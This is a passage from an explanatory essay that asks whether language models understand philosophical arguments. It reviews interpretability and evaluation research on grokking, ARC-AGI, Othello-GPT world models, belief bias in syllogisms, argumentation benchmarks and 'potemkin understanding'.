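The addition network's rule cannot change once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to find a new rule while working on a new problem. Philosophy requires both kinds. For example, a philosopher may stipulate that people are "answerable" for any harm they could have prevented without suffering as great a harm themselves, and then ask whether a lifeguard is answerable for a drowning on her day off. Earlier reading doesn't supply that definition, so the reader has to learn it and apply it at once.

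The best-known tests of fluid understanding are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. In the original format, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One such rule is that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that these puzzles are typically hard for language models, but recent results have made that claim out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system in that year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

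ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games that come with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The model wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

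It is hard to attribute all this to rules fixed in training. A particularly clear case is the system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, which scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. It tested hypotheses about each game in short bursts of moves, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. The rules of a new game were therefore in readable text that the system had just written, not in its weights.

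These results make it credible that a current model could learn the definition of "answerable" from a prompt and apply it to the lifeguard. They are less relevant to whether the definition is good. A player with a wrong hypothesis about a game finds out within a few moves, because the piece doesn't go where they expected. Someone who has misjudged an objection to Singer gets no comparable feedback.

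### From grokking to philosophical understanding

Someone who takes grokking as a reason to think that language models understand philosophical arguments needs four claims:

1. Small networks find general rules, and do not only memorise.
2. Large language models find general rules too.
3. Philosophical argument has rules of a kind that a network could find in this way.
4. A language model uses those rules when it answers a philosophical question.

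The first claim, that networks can find rules, is well established, since a single well-understood case is enough to show it. The claim holds even though researchers chose tasks with short, exact rules and networks failed to find a rule for some of them.

There is also good evidence for the second claim, though little of it comes from the two pretraining studies. Li et al. and Muckatira et al. found delays and internal changes consistent with the discovery of a rule, but did not extract the rule itself. Better evidence comes from circuits that researchers have identified in trained language models. Beckmann and Queloz mention one that compares the size of numbers, and another in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is nearly full. The Haiku circuit rotates an internal representation of the number of characters so far, which resembles the addition network's clock.

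Large models learn at least partial rules, even if these circuits do very narrow jobs and the method for adding 36 + 59 looks more like a collection of tricks than a rule. A mechanism that gives the last digit of a sum implements a rule, though an incomplete one. The argument doesn't require the models to have grokked, because a rule learned without delay would support it equally well.

The third claim is much more doubtful, because every modular sum has one right answer, while most philosophical questions have no answer that everyone accepts. Grokking depends on there being a rule to find, and when Varma and colleagues gave networks sums with random answers, the networks could only memorise them. Verdicts on Singer's fourth premise are not random, but philosophers disagree about it, and the best predictor of a verdict may be the philosopher's broader views. Utilitarians, for instance, tend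 to accept the premise and libertarians tend to reject it. A network that had learned this pattern could predict a new paper's verdict quite well without weighing any reasons for or against the premise.

Verdicts are only a small part of what philosophers write, however. A model can better predict the next paragraph of a careful paper if it keeps track of what the author has conceded, which premise is disputed and what would follow if that premise were false. These patterns are much the same whichever side the author takes, and logical validity has exact rules. So it is reasonable to expect that training could produce general methods for three of the abilities involved in understanding an argument: judging whether a conclusion follows, identifying the premise that an objection disputes, and saying what else changes when a detail changes.

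The idea that training could find a rule for judging a premise's plausibility is far more speculative. Moral particularists deny that general principles settle moral questions. If they are right, there is no compact rule about obligation for training to find. A model might still acquire good judgement without one, as people learn to recognise faces without a formula, but modular addition would then be a poor guide to how it does so.

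Neither of the two pretraining papers mentions a study of grokking on philosophical arguments in its review of earlier work. The closest work either mentions is Wang and colleagues' study of small networks that learned to combine two facts. Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which a small network also improved abruptly, is even closer because it used arguments like "Socrates is human". But every problem in both experiments had a single right answer, so they support only the part of the third claim that was already plausible.

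The fourth claim could fail even if the other three are true. A model might contain a sound method for judging whether a conclusion follows and still base its answer on a stock summary or on how believable the conclusion is. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which something like this happens. The risk is probably greatest with famous arguments such as Singer's, because the model has memorised the most material about them.

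A defender can reply that people also rely on shortcuts, and that nobody concludes from this that they understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison up to a point, but say that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that cover many cases. This contrast is less sharp than it used to be, because current models often correct themselves in a written chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact rules. But a written correction doesn't show which mechanism produced the final answer. Researchers could establish the mechanism for modular addition by removing five frequencies and watching the loss rise, but they don't yet know what to remove to run the same test on a judgement about Singer's fourth premise.

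## Othello-GPT: an internal board built from move sequences

In a board game, unlike in a dispute about Singer's fourth premise, the rules determine exactly which piece is on which square, so researchers know what to look for inside a network. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of Othello moves and then searched its activity for a representation of the board.

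### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty, Black can play E4, which turns D4 black.

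Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the squares played, with an arbitrary token for each square. Their network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next token. It never received a board or the rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to D4. It was in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

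To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, from the random training games. This excluded about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it had never seen. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so it may have seen some of the test positions in training, but it could not have recalled the sequences themselves.

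### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

A disc's colour depends on who played it and on every later capture, so nobody can read it directly off the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than their 27 per cent in an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 25 per cent in an untrained network. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to recover, since the probes' flexibility alone can't explain the difference.

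Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour rather than by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each, so it needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of squares, against 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a probe that uses a single direction for "black" on every turn will do badly.

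The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

Probes alone cannot establish that the network uses this board to predict moves, so Li and colleagues changed the represented board without changing the list of moves. Suppose that E4 is legal for Black only because the white disc on D4 lies between it and the black disc on C4. The researchers alter the network's activity until the probe classifies C4 as white. If the network uses this board, it should stop predicting E4 and start predicting any moves that have become legal.

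They made 1,000 changes of this kind and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, while its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68. Another 1,000 changes produced boards that no legal game could reach, so the network cannot have memorised what to play on them. It averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, against 2.59 for its predictions from before the change. This is strong evidence that the network applies something like the rules of Othello to the board it represents. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity.

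Beckmann and Queloz count tracking a changing situation as part of state-of-the-world understanding, and Othello-GPT tracks its board. But the interventions do not show how the network computes the board state from the moves.

### Local rules and the end of the game

The network seems to do so with many rough rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes one in which the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be "yours" if someone has played A4 and B4 and C4 are not empty. The rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The report also found hundreds of units that each respond to a few patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Other units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are seldom legal early on.

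The report does not rule out a compact method working alongside these rules. But many rough rules working in parallel may be the practical solution, because Othello-GPT has only eight layers to account for up to 60 moves, while a person can update the board after every move. The rules are evidence against a short algorithm like the one the addition network found, but they can still combine to produce an accurate internal board.

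The network also relies less on its internal board late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues found more and more cases where they could read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could be read. Most empty squares become legal as the board fills up, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves at this stage, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network apparently uses both the board and a shortcut.

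### Good predictions and incoherent maps

Legal moves are weaker evidence of an internal board than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

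They proposed two stricter tests. A compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are legal in one but not the other. They applied both tests to Othello-GPT and to networks that had learned taxi routes through Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A perfect score is 1:

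| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks chose legal turns almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues forced that network to take the legal turn it ranked least likely at one step in ten, only 6 per cent of its routes remained valid. They also drew a map from the random-route network's routes, and it contained nonexistent flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. A map drawn from genuine routes, with random errors added at the network's own error rate, was much more accurate, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the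 result.

The same tests support the original Othello result only for the network trained on random games, since the one trained on championship games failed them. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games fairly well without learning what would follow from an unusual move. The championship network also trained on far fewer games, which may explain part of the difference. Published philosophy is more like championship games than random ones, because authors rarely write down replies they consider hopeless. A language model may therefore have had little training in explaining why a bad reply fails.

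### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map inside the random-route network than its routes had suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least 90 per cent of the time. A probe given an intersection and a turn could predict the next intersection correctly in 89 per cent of cases.

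They then "teleported" the taxi by replacing the represented intersection with another one near the destination. In a set of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never chose that turn without the change, and inserting a random intersection produced it only 8 per cent of the time. The network also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this "goal compass" left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

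The network makes mistakes mainly because it loses track of the taxi's location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. Journeys in training typically began nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map. Far into a long journey, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may act as if the taxi were somewhere else. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test journeys to avoid requiring longer-range planning than in training.

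When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that poor localisation caused many of the failures, though 0.69 is still well short of a perfect score. But Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify no more than 17 per cent of intersections in either of the networks trained on shortest routes, so the original criticism still looks right for those networks.

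They conclude that researchers should focus less on whether a network "has a world model" and more on how it represents its surroundings, tracks its position and uses both to act. A network can do one of these well and another badly.

### Kepler without Newton

A network that predicts very well may not have learned what researchers hoped it would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it briefly to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. One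 was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins represented by unrelated symbols, and the network had learned only roughly which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, their transformers learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. An ellipse predicts a planet's path well but does not show what would happen if a second star came near, so it is useful to ask which changes a network's model can handle.

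Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. When they trained networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Some networks reconstructed the board incorrectly but in a way that left the legal moves exactly right. Still, learning to predict moves helped with other questions about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that learned this task from scratch.

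### A board for a philosophical debate

The equivalent of a board in philosophy would be a record of which claims stand, which are under attack, and by what. Suppose a defender of Singer asserts that donations to aid agencies prevent suffering, and the debate continues:

1. An objector says that aid seldom reaches the hungry.
2. The defender cites a survey that found most of the food arrived.
3. The objector points out that the agencies chose which villages the survey covered.

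The first remark puts the defender's claim under attack, the second restores it and the third puts it under attack again. The third remark does this without mentioning the claim, just as a disc placed on one square can change the colour of a disc several squares away. A model that doesn't track the claim's status might still write a plausible fourth remark, because "a defender might reply that the survey was representative" fits almost any dispute about a survey.

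None of these studies of games, taxis and orbits looked inside a model for a record of a debate. The nearest test, a set of seating puzzles in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper, examined only the models' answers. With three people in three seats, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats from C" leave the same arrangements possible, so any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study is more useful for showing how to run such a test than for predicting how a current model would do.

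Researchers could run a similar test on the aid debate by rewording the remarks, or by mentioning the survey's weakness before its result, and asking each time which claims stand. They could also use probes to look for the model's record of the debate, then alter it. If they changed the third remark's status from "unanswered" to "withdrawn" in that record but left the transcript unchanged, the model should go back to treating the survey as support for Singer. The Othello work suggests that they should choose their categories carefully, because a probe for "true" and "false" claims might find nothing in a model that records what each speaker has accepted.

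Such an experiment needs an agreed record of the debate to compare with the model's. It is fairly easy to agree on what the speakers have asserted, conceded or left unanswered, but harder to agree on whether an objection succeeds. Whether the choice of villages undermines the survey depends on how the agencies chose them and how much the villages differ, and careful readers may disagree. A model could keep a perfect record of the debate and still misjudge the objection, just as the Othello-GPT trained on random games can tell which moves are legal but never had to learn which are good.

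## Syllogisms: judging validity when the conclusion is implausible

Careful readers can settle whether Singer's conclusion follows from his premises, even if they never agree on whether an objection to him succeeds. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so researchers can generate thousands of arguments and know whether each one is valid. They can also give an argument an absurd conclusion to test whether a model is judging the reasoning or only the conclusion. Philosophers often need to judge the two separately. Someone who dislikes the idea that she ought to give away her spare money may look for a gap in Singer's logic when her real disagreement is with premise 4.

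### Valid arguments with absurd conclusions

Most of this research uses syllogisms, in which two premises connect three terms and the conclusion connects two of them. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination of validity and believability:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
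|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form. The whale argument has a false first premise, but it is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The rose argument is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true, because plenty of things that need water are not flowers. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject one because its conclusion is not. People have this bias too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi,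 2025) cites a 1983 experiment in which people often accepted invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions.

They then tested language models on 1,280 syllogisms about labradors, dogs, cats and the like, covering every combination of premises with both plausible and implausible conclusions. Two of the models got these percentages right:

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
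|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, implausible | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, plausible | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it rejected 39 per cent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and none of those with plausible ones. Writing out its reasoning first removed most of the difference.

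### A circuit for "All A are B"

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the part of a network that tracks logical form. They gave the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" to GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The model completes the syllogism correctly if it gives "C" a higher probability than "B". Because the terms are letters, knowledge of the world can't help.

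To locate the mechanism, they recorded the network's activity on this text and then replaced the second "B" with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They ran the broken version repeatedly, each time restoring one piece of activity from the original run. If the preference for "C" came back, that piece helped to carry the link. The circuit they found works roughly like this:

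1. Early layers favour "B", because the text so far repeats the start of "All A are B".
2. Several attention heads register that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head near the middle of the network uses this to make "B" less probable.
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the text, and it becomes the most probable answer.

When the syllogisms used letters as terms, removing these heads damaged the model's performance, and keeping only these heads preserved it. The circuit also worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or "All … are" with "Each … is". Its method is still odd, since it starts towards the wrong answer and then corrects this. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so they did not establish that the circuit would avoid completing an invalid one. GPT-2 Medium is also poor at syllogisms, completing 67 per cent of those of this form correctly and only 4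 per cent of those in its worst form.

With real words, the circuit was still necessary. Keeping only the circuit restored most of the performance on arguments with true premises, but not on those with false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which carry knowledge of the world, interfere with the circuit. But if those heads only pushed the model towards believable answers, removing them should have improved performance, so they probably also help in some way. Better evidence of interference comes from changing the argument's subject, for instance from pilots to some other group, which should not affect the model's preference for "blond" over "people". The change had almost no effect with letters, but with words it considerably reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

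### Correcting the bias from inside

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a more direct link between validity and plausibility. In each model, they identified the direction in which activity shifts when the model judges an argument valid, and the direction in which it shifts when the model judges a statement true (the plausibility direction). The similarity between the two was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the models above, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The validity direction had little in common with the directions for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request is harmful. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers reversed many of the models' judgements of validity, so the overlap affects their answers. Written reasoning reduced the bias, but the two directions were no less similar, and the researchers do not know how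 it reduced the bias.

They guess that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so a model seldom needs to tell validity from truth. If they are right, the Othello network trained on championship games had the same problem, because it rarely saw the moves that good players avoid. Philosophy should be a partial exception, because philosophers often derive an absurd conclusion to show that a premise is false.

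In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the bias in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes detected both validity and plausibility most accurately about three quarters of the way through the layers. At that depth, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations for wrong verdicts from its average for right ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations while it judged new syllogisms. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved from 58 to 74 per cent correct, and its bias fell from 44 points to 6.

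This is less impressive than it looks, because their measure of bias also counts a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid". Adding the correction tended to make models better at invalid arguments and subtracting it made them better at valid ones, which suggests that it partly shifts this tendency. Bertolazzi and colleagues found something similar with their own correction, which cut Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 35 points to 7 but raised its accuracy by less than one point. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly.

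The fixed correction did not help two of the models, so for these Valentino and colleagues chose the correction's direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activity with stored activity from arguments they had already labelled, guessed from the closest matches whether the new argument was valid, and set the direction accordingly. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent. The model's activity therefore contained information about validity that its answers often did not reflect, though the method also relied on the researchers' labels to judge validity. Corrections derived from syllogisms transferred poorly to other reasoning tasks. On one test of longer deductions, Llama 3.2 1B gained 4 points and Gemma 2 9B lost 10.

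### The best models on ordinary syllogisms

Belief bias on simple syllogisms has largely disappeared from strong models. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got at least 99 per cent right, and believability changed their accuracy by less than 2 points. Those models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are unlikely to do worse.

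The large biases that Poddar and colleagues report for weaker models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B did 47 points better when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. But the study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the cases where the two agree are invalid arguments and most of the cases where they conflict are valid ones. A program that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly, recognising only 16 per cent of the valid arguments.

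The 2026 round of SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, included a task on separating validity from plausibility. Its organisers wrote beforehand that nobody had fully solved the problem. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the English syllogisms with a system that extracts each argument's form and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real terms, and it reached 96 per cent accuracy.

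This domain is small enough that the first system can judge syllogisms well by checking their form against a complete table, whatever they are about. That method would not help with Singer's argument, which has four premises and isn't a syllogism. A near-perfect score means that a model can ignore the absurdity of a conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model can judge any argument a philosopher might write.

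### Errors that people also make

Some mistakes have nothing to do with whether the conclusion is believable. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is the true one. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 60 per cent of people said that it does follow.

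The erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek for "question") explains why. People treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. When they hear about Sally's king, they keep the answer that mentions a king and drop the other too early. Richardson and colleagues used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should tempt people into a fallacy. They put the problems in invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust", and asked 38 models what followed, if anything.

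The models drew a logically correct conclusion 41 per cent of the time on average. Models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were ones the theory predicts people will make. The correlation between ranking and this share was modest, at 0.36, and the study found no sign that higher-ranked models committed more of these fallacies overall.

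Reversing the premises often helped, as it does with people, although their order doesn't affect validity. After the reversal, GPT-4.5 answered correctly in 68 per cent of the cases where it had committed a fallacy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in half. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and those that reason before answering were limited to 2,400 tokens of reasoning. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about current models, which can reason for much longer.

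### Long orderings and new wording

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should count as having a logical ability only if it succeeds across a whole family of problems, regardless of their size or wording. They give the model statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask which of the two people at the ends is in front. In a second version, they shuffle the statements and reword some of them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", without changing the answer.

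With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 averaged 73 per cent correct but got both versions right only 57 per cent of the time. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the original version from 93 to 71 per cent over lines of all lengths. It answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the reworded questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Reasoning before answering greatly improved accuracy. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting got more than 99 per cent right on both versions, for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94 per cent right on the original version and 65 per cent on the reworded one. Jiang and Zhai count this as a failure of competence. They borrow the term from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished knowing a language from using it without slips, but a person who knows what "behind" means would also make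 mistakes with 2,048 names. The size of the drop between versions is harder to put down to such slips, because both describe the same line. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the first person in the line is in front of everybody, so a model can answer from one statement about her without following the chain.

### Arguments that defeat one another

Philosophical debates usually involve arguments that defeat one another, as in the dispute over the aid survey, rather than a single deduction. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from such conflicts. In its 1,440 problems, nearly all written in symbols, an argument can attack another's premises, its conclusion or the step between them. Someone who objects that the agencies chose the villages is attacking the step, because they accept the survey's result but deny that it shows much. Formal rules determine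 which attacks succeed, and a program computes which claims remain undefeated.

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models in 42 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, solved 82 per cent of the problems completely, and the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63 per cent. One of the twelve tasks, which is close to locating the premise that an objection attacks, requires the model to say where the support for a defeated claim breaks down and which counterarguments are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash got only 57.5 per cent of these problems completely right, although it scored 94 out of 100 when partly correct answers earned credit. Across the models examined, most incomplete answers to the analysis tasks contained a wrong judgement, and hardly any failed because of their layout.

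A mostly correct analysis can be useless in a debate, because one misjudged attack may reverse the verdict on everything that depends on it. Success rates also fell as the structures became more complex. Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88 per cent in the first third of the levels to 76.5 per cent in the last third, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 57.5 to 35 per cent. This is the best evidence here of a weakness in a strong 2026 model, but it doesn't show how Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models would do, since the test didn't include them.

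The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on more problems of the same kind. On problems it had not seen, it improved from 24 to 80 per cent at changing a debate so that a chosen claim would win or lose, but only from 16 to 27 per cent at analysing debates as they stood. So a model can become good at changing the outcome of a debate while remaining poor at explaining who is winning and why.

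### Shallow processing or human error

Some people take errors like these as evidence of shallow processing. They think a model that rejects the whale argument is using the odd conclusion as a cue, without following the reasoning at all. They expect a more capable model, which has learned more and better cues, to do well on familiar kinds of problem but fail again on a new kind where those cues don't indicate whether an argument is valid.

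Others think models do reason, but with human faults. People who accept the rose argument can usually see their mistake once they hear the one about mice. If models are similar, more capable ones should make fewer mistakes when they have time to work a problem through, and their remaining mistakes should be on the same kinds of problems that people get wrong. A more pessimistic version of this view is that models learn human fallacies from human text and will keep reproducing them as they get better at predicting that text.

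The best models show almost no belief bias, which counts against the first reading, at least where the cue is believability. The improvement that comes with written reasoning also counts against it. GPT-4.1's trouble with "left" and "right" supports the first reading for quick answers. The card-type errors follow a human pattern, which fits the second reading, but the correlation is too modest to be strong evidence, and models and humans could make the same errors for different reasons.

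The two readings are also less opposed than they seem. People take shallow shortcuts too, such as dropping John's queen because the word "king" has turned up again. Such an error shows what someone did on one occasion, but not whether they have a better method available. GPT-2 Medium, for example, had a working circuit alongside the influences that disturbed it. Repeated tests with different content are therefore more informative than any single mistake.

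A philosopher could test for this with Singer's argument by keeping its form and making its content absurd. Untidy hedges are very bad. Well-off people can prevent some of them by trimming their neighbours' hedges, without sacrificing anything morally significant. If people can prevent something very bad without such a sacrifice, they ought to. Therefore, well-off people ought to trim their neighbours' hedges. A model with belief bias would classify this argument as invalid, whereas one that understands it would classify it as valid and identify the first premise as the problem.

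## Defining a concept but misapplying it: tests of shallow competence

A model could define "valid" correctly and still misjudge the argument about hedges. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Why exams work for people

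A teacher can usually find out whether a student knows what a haiku is by asking a few questions, without showing her every possible poem, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get her examples wrong in the same way each time, so one good question is enough to reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each piece of text it treats as correct and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is f\*, so a person who gets them all right understands the concept. But a model's interpretation might lie outside Fₕ, in which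 case it could agree with f\* on every keystone question and differ from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That is slightly too strong, since an exam might happen to catch mistakes that no person would make. But the argument does show that we can't just assume a model's exam score means the same thing as a student's.

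### The rhyme that GPT-4o missed

In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then asked it to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o answered "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

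"Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the most noticeable sound in the poem and ignored the line's position. That would be the kind of shallow cue sceptics suspect. Rhyme is also awkward for language models because they receive text as tokens rather than sounds.

The full test used seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model's definition was right, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. Averaged over the seven models, the percentages of failures were roughly:

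| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

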